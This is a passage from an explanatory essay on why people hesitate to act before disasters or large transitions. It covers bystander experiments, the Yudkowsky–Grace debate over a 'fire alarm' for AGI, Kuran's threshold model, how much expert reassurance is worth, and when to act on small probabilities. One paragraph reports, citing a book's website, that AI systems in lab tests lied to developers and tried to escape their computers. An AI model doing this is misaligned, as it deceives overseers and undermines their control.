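In practice the causes act together. In 1976 Latané and Darley used cameras and monitors to control whether participants could see another bystander and whether that bystander could see them. People helped least when they and the bystander could see each other, so both seeing others and being seen seem to matter.

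### What later experiments found

Many experiments have confirmed that people are less likely to act when others are present, though few have repeated the smoke study with groups of real participants. A 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida covered studies with about 6,000 people. According to Barleben and O'Mahony, people alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% helped when alone, and less than 53% when with others.

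The recent study most similar to the smoke study used a real fire alarm. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) gave participants a dull picture-matching task and, after ten minutes, set off the siren and flashing lights above the door. Of 25 people tested alone, 17 left. When an actor beside the participant glanced at the alarm and kept working, 3 of 25 left. When the actor got up and left, 23 of 25 did too. They ran the same test with another 75 people in virtual reality and found a similar but weaker pattern.

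Calm faces seem to mislead people most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is early in a transition. In an experiment by Russell Clark and Larry Word (1972), participants heard a workman fall and cry out in pain, and all of them helped, whether alone or in a group. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. The crowds were often large, so most individuals may still have done nothing, but it was clear to everyone that a fight was happening.

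People can also misread what the rest of their country thinks. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues (2022) found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, while Americans on average guessed that only 37% to 43% did. Unlike the smoke experiment, this study measured both what people thought and what they believed others thought.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky opens *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* with the smoke experiment. He infers that people in the smoke-filled room hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm removes this fear by creating *common knowledge*: everyone hears it, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and so on. He infers this because people respond more readily to an alarm than to smoke coming from under a door, even though he considers the alarm weaker evidence of a fire. He cannot remember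 ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was a fire.

Yudkowsky then applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything the human mind can. Many people who thought AGI was far off proposed to start work on its dangers once it was closer. His argument against waiting runs roughly as follows:

1. People put off acting on a possible danger largely because others might think them foolish, though they experience this as uncertainty about the danger.
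2. An alarm would free them to act, because everyone would know that everyone accepted it.
3. Until AGI exists, every sign that it is near will be open to dispute.
4. So no such alarm will come in time, and people who wait for one will wait too long.

Yudkowsky bases the third premise partly on his account of why experts misjudge technical distance and partly on the ambiguity of milestones. Some people once thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, observers could conclude that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than it had seemed, and Yudkowsky thinks they mostly learned the latter. He considered AlphaGo's 2016 victory at Go a better sign of general progress, but anyone could object that Go, too, was easier than it had seemed.

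To test the first premise, readers can imagine that they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and then that everyone else on Earth gives the same figure and agrees on what to do about it. If acting feels much easier in the second case, their hesitation was not really about the probability, which is the same in both. This is a good test for an individual to try, but agreement also makes action more effective, since many precautions work only if others join in. Someone may therefore reasonably hesitate to act alone without being embarrassed.

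Yudkowsky also borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers learned that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once, or at least draw up a schedule of what to do and when. Anyone who says it is too early to act but has no such schedule is probably procrastinating.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, accepts that fear of judgement makes people less cautious but doubts that alarms solve the problem. Grace (2021) points to a filmed rerun of the smoke study in which an alarm rang as well. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while people surrounded by calm actors stayed seated. In another filmed test, an audience heard a fire alarm and waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace also collected a month of tweets from people ignoring alarms in airports, hospitals and offices.

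The tweets show that people ignore alarms, but not how often, and some may have been about drills. Kinateder and Warren's experiment is stronger evidence that people ignore them. Their alarm was loud and visible to both people in the room, and only a fifth of participants in the real room thought it was part of the experiment. If the alarm had created common knowledge that leaving was acceptable, one passive companion should not have cut the share of people who left from 68% to 12%.

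*Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* reports a similar response on a bus that researchers stopped in a tunnel and surrounded with artificial smoke. The passengers talked about the smoke and grew nervous, but stayed in their seats even when a siren sounded. The first of them left only after a recorded voice told everyone to go to the nearest exit. However, the passengers knew they were in an evacuation experiment, and the delay was short, with the first leaving just 14 seconds after the siren.

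Grace thinks real alarms work by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, and carrying the authority of a school or employer that expects everyone to leave. People can also act without an alarm. One person asks whether anybody else smells smoke, another sniffs the air, a third goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried as it learns more.

According to Grace, concern about larger dangers has mostly grown the same way. In the early 1970s a few biologists worried about experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Others came to share their worry, and in 1975 they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, though some scientists objected to the end. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The US National Academy of Sciences supported them in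 a 1976 report, and several countries restricted the gases. Concern about climate change also grew over decades, and Grace knows of no single event after which everyone accepted it.

Grace concludes that people should keep watching the evidence and correct for a bias towards calm, instead of assuming the evidence will never be clearer than it is now. A famous scientist who calls something dangerous may do more than a technical milestone to make worry respectable, because the scientist takes on the risk of embarrassment.

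Grace is less sure than Yudkowsky that the group in the smoke-filled room is the one making the mistake. Three people have more information between them than one, and the smoke was harmless. But the students barely shared what they knew, and they had almost nothing to lose by reporting the smoke, so it was sensible to report it even if a fire was unlikely.

### Whether gradual concern comes in time

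Grace's examples show that concern can grow without an alarm, but not that it grows quickly enough. At Asilomar, the worried scientists largely controlled the experiments, so a small group could act for everyone. Climate change had no such group, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were over 60% higher by the early 2020s than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. The early response to COVID-19 showed that in a fast epidemic, concern that builds over even a few weeks can come too late.

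The ozone case falls in between. Governments signed a framework treaty in March 1985, two months before scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, so the discovery did not start their cooperation. But they did not agree on binding cuts until 1987, and the discovery may have helped. Dramatic events do not always have this effect. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, reports mixed evidence that extreme weather makes people more worried about climate change, and even less clear evidence that it changes policy.

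*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that people can also get used to warnings. In laboratory tests, AI systems had already lied to their developers and tried to escape from the computers they ran on. Some people around 2010 had expected such behaviour to alarm the world. The general response was "a collective shrug", because each incident was rare, artificial or open to a harmless explanation. By the time a system tries the same thing more competently, the page argues, people will be used to it. On this view, gradual warnings may reduce concern, a possibility that Grace's account of escalating conversation does not allow for.

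According to the page, a disaster is unlikely to solve the problem either, because people tend to respond to a shock with plans they already have. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks but which some officials had already wanted to overthrow. If this is right, slow persuasion matters even if an alarm comes, because it determines what people are ready to do.

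In a footnote to the 2021 essay, Grace partly concedes the point about time. Grace suspects that people will coordinate on AI too late, but denies that the theory of fire alarms adds anything to this worry. So the two sides are closer on AI than their titles suggest. They disagree mainly about whether people are stuck until something prompts them to speak up, or are already acting but too slowly.

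### Kuran's hidden preferences

The economist Timur Kuran developed a model that can produce either result. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People living under a dictatorship often hide what they think, which Kuran calls *preference falsification*. Someone who dislikes the government weighs the discomfort of pretending to support it against the danger of opposing it openly, and the danger falls as more people join in. Each person therefore has a *threshold*, the share of the population that must already openly oppose the government before that person will.

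Kuran imagines a society of ten people with these thresholds, in percent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

Person 1 opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition stands at 10%. Persons 2 and 3 stay out because they would join only if it reached 20%. The society looks calm and could stay that way for years.

Now person 2 has a bad experience at a government office, and that person's threshold falls from 20 to 10. Nobody else's threshold changes. Person 2 joins and raises the opposition to 20%, which is enough for person 3. That makes 30%, so person 4 joins, and so on up to person 9. The opposition reaches 90%, and only person 10, who will never join, still supports the government.

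| Thresholds | Average threshold | Open opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 10% |
| 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 90% |
| 0, **10**, **30**, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 20% |
| 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 60, 100 | 30 | 10% |

In the third row, person 3 is slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 30. Person 2 has the same bad experience and takes the same risk, but the revolt stops at two people. In the fourth row, most people are much more willing to rebel than in the society that had a revolution, but nothing happens because nobody will be the second to join. An accurate survey of average discontent would have ranked these societies in the wrong order.

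Person 2 starts a revolution in one society and a failed protest in another, depending on person 3's threshold. Person 2 cannot know that threshold beforehand, because person 3 has good reason to hide it and may not even know it until the moment comes. So even the people who bring about a transition may be unable to foresee it. In January 1917 Lenin told a young audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, and the tsar fell within two months. A few months after the Berlin Wall opened, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. According to Kuran, 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

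This limit differs from the one Danto found. Danto's chronicler, who knows what is in everyone's mind, would know their thresholds and could see that one small change would bring down the government, though not when that change would come. Ordinary observers don't know the thresholds. American diplomats in Tehran could report only what Iranians did in public or were willing to tell them, and calm streets were compatible with any of the four rows in the table.

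After a revolution succeeds, it is hard to remember that it came as a surprise. People who supported the old government now have reason to say that they always opposed it. Historians collect their testimony and find discontent everywhere, so the outcome looks as though it had been coming for years.

One weakness of the model is that nobody can measure the thresholds in advance, so somebody can always find a set afterwards that fits what happened. The model also leaves out much of 1989, when the Soviet Union made it clear that it would not send troops to save its allies. This large public change lowered the danger for millions of people at once. The model shows that a small private change can be enough, but not that it was enough in 1989. It also does not apply to transitions that do not depend on what people dare to do in public, such as earthquakes, although the decision to sleep outdoors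 may involve thresholds of this kind.

An alarm could also start a movement in this model. If an announcement leads everyone in the quiet society in the first row to expect that 20% of the population will come out tomorrow, persons 2 and 3 join person 1, which makes 30%, and the movement again grows to 90%. The announcement changes what people expect others to do, but not their private opinions or thresholds, which is how Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works. If the thresholds rise in small enough steps, one worried person can set off the others without any announcement, much as in Grace's account. But everyone will wait in a society like the one in the fourth row, where most people are ready to be the third to come out but nobody is ready to be the second.

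## How much evidence an expert reassurance provides

People who cannot judge a danger themselves, and who know that calm neighbours may mislead them, often look to experts. How much a reassurance should calm them depends on how often experts reassure the public when no danger is coming, compared with how often they do so when one is.

Suppose a transition comes in 10% of comparable situations, so the odds are 1 to 9, and experts reassure the public in 90% of the situations where none is coming. If they also reassure the public before 60% of transitions, the likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 90%, or two thirds, and a reassurance lowers the odds to 2 to 27, a probability of about 7%. If they reassure the public before only 10% of transitions, the ratio is one ninth, and the probability falls to about 1%.

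| Share of real transitions before which experts reassure | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a reassurance | Probability if no reassurance comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 0.67 | 7% | 31% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1% | 50% |

The experts may use the same words in every row, so a listener has to ask whether they would have said the same thing if a transition had been coming. At L'Aquila they probably would have, because the head of civil protection had chosen the message before the scientists met. The last column shows that silence from experts who nearly always reassure the public can be stronger evidence than their reassurance would have been.

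Both rates have been measured for economists. An and colleagues found that forecasters surveyed the previous April predicted no recession for 97% of the years that had one and for 99% of the years that did not, a likelihood ratio of 0.97. By October of the year being forecast, the ratio had fallen to 0.24. The rare April forecasts of a recession were more informative, as 5 of the 13 were right, more than three times the base rate. Similarly, VoxEU reports that in September 2009 forecasters expected recessions in eight countries for 2010, and three of those countries had one.

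Nobody has made such a count for most kinds of transition, so a figure like 60% is a guess. But the guess matters a good deal, and people who say they do or don't "trust the experts" are making it without noticing.

### Agreement among experts

If ten experts independently reached the same reassuring view, and each opinion had a likelihood ratio of two thirds, the probability in the example would fall from 10% to about 0.2%. If all ten were repeating one analysis, it would fall only to about 7%.

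The American philosopher Alvin Goldman proves the general point in a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival experts, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). When a second expert agrees with a first, the combined likelihood ratio is

ratio for the first expert × (chance that the second agrees if the first is right ÷ chance that the second agrees if the first is wrong)

A disciple who believes whatever the first expert believes will agree whether that expert is right or wrong, so the second factor is 1 and the disciple's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who follows the first expert 80% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether the expert is right or wrong. A second opinion adds evidence only if its holder had some chance of catching the first expert's mistake, for example by doing a separate experiment or by looking for flaws in the first expert's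 reasons.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners should assume experts are independent unless they have reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are usually influenced by some of the same colleagues. Evidence from economic forecasting supports Goldman. The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* describes research in which the previous month's consensus strongly influenced each forecaster's next prediction and could lead the whole group far from the true value. An and colleagues found the forecasts of private economists and official bodies virtually identical, so someone who has heard one group learns little from the other. Shared data and theories can produce this agreement even if forecasters don't copy one another. Many British officials called beef safe, but most of their confidence came from a single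 comparison with scrapie.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some experts reassure the public with a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is the risk *if the report's argument is sound*. The total risk is

(risk if sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance that it is flawed)

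Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader sees a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. The reader's estimate of the total risk should be at least one in a million, however small the report's own figure is. The added risk is smaller than the chance of a flaw because something can be safe even when the argument for its safety is wrong.

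One in a thousand is a reasonable, perhaps low, estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical papers, which suggests that between 1 and 10 in every thousand would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The error can lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

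The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%. It also works in the other direction, so someone who claims to have shown that a disaster is 99.9999% certain should be less sure.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Before physicists switched on two large particle accelerators, some people worried that collisions inside them might destroy the Earth. One fear was that the collisions would create "strangelets", clumps of an unfamiliar form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The main reply was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and these have not destroyed the Moon or stars.

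Physicists used this reply to calculate that the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State was at most two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the maximum risk the physicists calculated.

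The argument did have a gap. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed. When they corrected for this, their upper limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' point that experts easily overlook flaws, though in this case the flaw had not hidden any danger.

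At the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, the fear was of small black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed:

1. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth long ago, without destroying it.
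3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave a figure of less than one in 10⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Ord and colleagues show that such a figure would provide little reassurance, because the argument behind it might be flawed. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives for the experiment, the total risk must be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about one in 6.5 million. Even if the chance that the safety argument is flawed is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, or about one in 650. They thought nobody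 had justified a figure that low, and asked for more analysis.

That figure may be easier to defend than Ord and colleagues suggest. If one of the three arguments contains a mistake, the other two may still hold, and even if all three fail, the collider destroys the Earth only if it makes black holes that are stable and grow fast. Ord and colleagues agree that several arguments are much better than one. If three independent arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three would fail is one in a billion. But these three come from the same two authors and share some of the same physics, so they provide less evidence than three independent arguments would, just as agreement among experts provides less evidence when they share the same reasons.

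The collider has since run for years without harm. That outcome was almost certain whether the risk was one in a million or one in 10⁴⁰, so it does not show who was right.

### Whether this reasoning inflates every risk

Critics object that the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because any argument that an action is safe may be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a mechanism by which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

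This works for pencils, but there is no sharp line between having a mechanism and having none, and somebody can usually imagine one. The formula also does not give the probability of a disaster if the safety argument fails. Choosing 10% for that probability produces a risk a thousand times as high as choosing 0.01%, and there is little evidence for either number. The formula is more useful for showing that a tiny figure is not justified than for producing a better one.

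A small probability deserves suspicion when it comes from a long chain of theory about something that has never happened. Lottery organisers, by contrast, can say with confidence that a ticket has a one in 10 million chance of winning, because they know how the draw works and can check it against many past draws.

*Probing the Improbable* acknowledges that the formula applies to the paper itself. But even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and that readers should take the one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% chance of a one in a million risk brings the total to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

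### Lists of experts who were wrong

A list of failed reassurances, like the collections of foolish quotations about flight, shows little about how often experts are wrong. In 1,000 situations like those in the opening example, 100 transitions occur. Experts who reassure the public before 60% of them will make 60 mistakes, and much better experts, who do so before only 10%, will still make ten. Both groups will also give 810 correct reassurances, which such lists leave out. Since either group would make enough mistakes to fill a list of ten, the list is hardly evidence about which kind of expert one is dealing with.

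Hindsight makes the mistakes on such lists look worse than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* describes an experiment in which students read about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Fischhoff didn't tell one group how the event ended. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so three of the four received false information. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been.

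| Outcome | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, covering four events. In all 24 comparisons, the students who believed an outcome had happened thought it had been more probable than other students did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Their belief also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those told of a British victory gave more weight than the others to the sentence saying that the British officers had learned caution after some defeats.

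Students might reasonably learn something about colonial wars from hearing who won, so Fischhoff asked other students to answer as they would have if they had *not* known the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. When students guessed what others who did not know the outcome had said, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. In both tasks, students failed to reproduce the uncertainty of people who did not know the outcome.

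Attempts to repeat the second of these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's replication register entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and found a moderately large effect. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found at most a small effect. The other has almost the same title and wording, so the two may report the same data. The evidence for hindsight bias does not depend on this one design. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes evidence from many experiments and real settings, and adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

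Hindsight bias will probably make a reader who knows that BSE infected people think the sick cat in Bristol was a clearer sign than it was in May 1990, and knowing about the bias will not help much. Comparing the signs with those in cases where nothing happened, as Kern and colleagues did with the diplomatic cables, works better because it does not rely on anyone remembering that they were uncertain.

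### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation have also listed scares that came to nothing. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter of the European Environment Agency's report on late lessons, examines 88 cases described as false alarms, mostly taken from a few books by such critics. For each case, Hansen and Tickner looked up what international scientific panels had concluded, then national ones, and then the research literature.

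They counted a case as a real false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Their full list sorts the cases as follows:

| Judgement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | 11 |
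| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 |
| A real false alarm | 4 |

Two of the four false alarms were the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 and a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to occur in people. The others were American limits on irradiating food and a government decision in 1971 to plant extra maize because of a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

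The result depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. Several large studies then found no link, but the case does not count as a false alarm because no health agency restricted the vaccine. It was still a false alarm for a listener deciding whether to believe the warning. If all eleven alarms on which regulators did not act were false, 15 of these 43 cases, or about one in three, would be false alarms and the other 28 would be real risks. That share is an upper limit, since some of the eleven may have been real dangers.

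The standard of proof also favours the authors' conclusion, because it is hard to show that something is harmless. The authors note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), a reply to an earlier version of the study, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objects that their criteria could classify non-existent risks as real. For example, he says the authors sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, or a disputed statistical association as a proven cause.

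Hansen and Tickner favour precaution and sorted the cases themselves. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort them differently, and published the whole list so that others could try. At least one doubtful judgement does not help their side, since they left BSE among the undecided cases although people had already died of its human form.

Sorting the 88 cases differently would still not give the share of warnings that are false. Critics chose these cases as their best examples, so they are not a sample of all warnings, and they concern health and the environment rather than wars, financial crises or new technologies. The study does show that many famous "false alarms" were not false alarms, so it is worth checking whether earlier warnings really came to nothing before dismissing a new one on that basis.

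### Tests a layperson can apply

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson decide which expert to believe: each expert's arguments, credentials, track record and conflicts of interest, and how many other experts agree with them.

Laypeople usually cannot judge technical arguments themselves, but they can follow a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no reply, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only reflect practice in debating. A layperson can usefully test a reassurance by raising the objection the experts would find hardest to answer. The BSE working party had stated the hardest objection to its own reassurance, which was that the comparison with scrapie might fail. In May 1990, a layperson could have asked officials what they now made of that objection.

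Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the papers funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole gap, because companies may have mainly funded studies of their more promising drugs. Still, a favourable paper is weak evidence if it comes from a group that publishes favourable results 95% of the time, though an unfavourable one from that group deserves attention.

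Goldman thinks a good track record may be the best evidence that an expert is reliable. A layperson in 2001 could not check an astronomer's prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone outside there on the day will be able to. Laypeople can therefore judge experts by their earlier predictions whose dates have passed.

A simple count of correct predictions is misleading when events are rare. A forecaster who predicted no recession every time in An and colleagues' data would have been right in 88% of cases but would have missed every recession. The listener needs to know separately what the expert said before past transitions and in quiet times. These are the two rates in the opening example.

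Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics and checked them against what happened. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average the experts did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Most questions had three possible answers, so events picked at random would have happened about 33% of the time. An expert's judgement that an event was impossible was therefore some evidence against it, but much weaker evidence than the word "impossible" implies.

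Tetlock's better forecasters drew on many ideas and readily admitted mistakes, while the worse ones explained most things with one big idea. Famous experts did worse than obscure ones. In later forecasting tournaments for an American intelligence research agency, Tetlock and colleagues found that a small group of volunteers stayed unusually accurate year after year. They tended to start from base rates, give exact probabilities and revise them often in small steps. Most questions were settled within about a year, so the tournaments provide little evidence that anyone can forecast decades ahead.

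A listener can look for the same habits in an expert who says that nothing is coming: giving a probability and a date, starting from how often such things happen, and being able to say what would be a reason to worry. An expert who can name such a reason has at least thought about how the world would look if the reassurance were wrong.

### The case for deferring anyway

These tests can mislead people. Someone who wants to reject a reassurance can nearly always find a conflict of interest, a shared assumption or an old mistake, and seldom examines the dissenter as closely. Parents who distrusted the health agencies over the measles vaccine could cite the agencies' earlier assurances that beef was safe. The agencies were right about the vaccine, but vaccination rates in Britain fell. Their reassurance also passed the more important tests, because separate research groups had studied large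 numbers of children and would probably have found any sizeable effect.

A person who stops deferring to experts still has to rely on somebody's judgement, usually their own. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes laypeople's attempts to settle technical questions themselves as extremely unpromising, since experts' training gives them a significant advantage. Even in the middle row of the opening table, where experts reassure the public before most real transitions, 93 of every 100 reassurances are correct, so someone who took each one as a sign of danger would nearly always be wrong.

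In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, or even than chance, and have much the same biases as novices. If that were true everywhere, every expert reassurance would have a likelihood ratio of 1, but it is clearly false of astronomers predicting eclipses and of economists in October. It is closer to the truth for the political forecasts that Tetlock collected. In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that it deserves trust where events follow regular patterns and experts soon learn whether they were right. Large historical transitions seldom meet either condition.

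Deferring to experts therefore makes most sense on questions they deal with often, and less on whether something unprecedented is about to happen. Even on that question, a layperson with no special knowledge has little reason to move far from the experts' own probability. But the public often hears only that there is "no cause for alarm", which an expert might say whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in ten. Someone who wants to defer therefore has to ask what probability the expert has in mind.

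## Acting on a small probability of something very large

Early in 1939, news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard had almost given up on a chain reaction, and in December 1938 had asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent. Now he wanted to keep further results from Germany, and he asked his friend I. I. Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi so. Fermi answered "Nuts!", and Rabi and Szilard went to his office to find out why. As Szilard later told the story, Fermi saw only a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

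Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Fermi's approach suits a scientist, who tries not to believe anything false, and Szilard's suits someone responsible for safety. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes Szilard's remark that the two men rarely disagreed about science but differed from the start over "principles of action". They could therefore have agreed on the ten per cent estimate and still disagreed about what to do.

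Yudkowsky (2013), in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, thinks Fermi's estimate of the chance of a chain reaction was too low, because known physics already pointed towards one. That was harder to see at the time, because the reaction depends on an isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and the first measurements at Columbia made it look barely possible. Yudkowsky also suspects that Fermi would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. The suspicion is unfair to a man famous for his estimates, but people who know what will follow from a number can pick one small enough to excuse them from acting.

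### The action threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C, and without it there is a probability p of a loss L. Acting costs C whatever happens, while not acting costs p × L on average. Someone who wants the lower average cost should therefore act if

p > C ÷ L

This ratio is the *action threshold*. Roulston and Smith (2004) calculate it for Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10 to chase off a wolf, they lose $60. If nobody comes, the wolf takes three sheep worth $600 in all. The threshold is $60/$600, or 10%, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms may be false.

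If a precaution costs $1 and prevents a loss of $50, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 2%. Suppose 100 warnings come, each with a 3% chance of being right. Acting on all of them costs $100, and ignoring them costs $150 on average. Acting is the better policy, even though an average of 97 of the 100 precautions are wasted. But it will look foolish much of the time. There is a 54% chance that the first 20 warnings are all false, which would leave people who acted on them $20 worse off than people who ignored them.

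Some alarms are too weak to act on even when the threshold for acting is low. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives how good a warning system must be for acting on its alarms to cost less than never acting. An alarm's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the alarm is before a real danger as at other times, must exceed the odds at the threshold divided by the odds before the alarm. For a danger with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a threshold of 2%, the ratio must exceed 1/49 divided by 1/999, or about 20, so an alarm with a ratio of five is not worth acting on.

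Averages also leave out how bad the worst case is. Stephenson simulates a month of daily forecasts of a hazard that occurs about once a month. The average loss is lowest with a system that raises the alarm on 8% of harmless days, but the loss in an unusually bad month is lowest with one that does so on 23%. People who could not recover from a large loss therefore have reason to accept more false alarms than the simple threshold implies.

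Mount Ontake in Japan erupted in September 2014 with hardly any warning and killed 63 people. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, ran a machine-learning program on seismic records from before the eruption. It would have raised 40 false alarms, but closing the summit at every alarm would still have reduced losses by about 90%. The estimate assumes that people would have obeyed every closure and is based on a single eruption.

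At Mount Ruapehu in New Zealand, by contrast, no eruption in the records killed anyone, and towards the end of the period the modelled precautions had cost more than doing nothing. Ardid and colleagues warn that risk can grow during such a quiet spell. Their warning is reasonable for a volcano with a known history of eruptions. But people whose alarms never come true can say the same, so they need other evidence that the danger exists.

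### COVID-19 and the missing percentage

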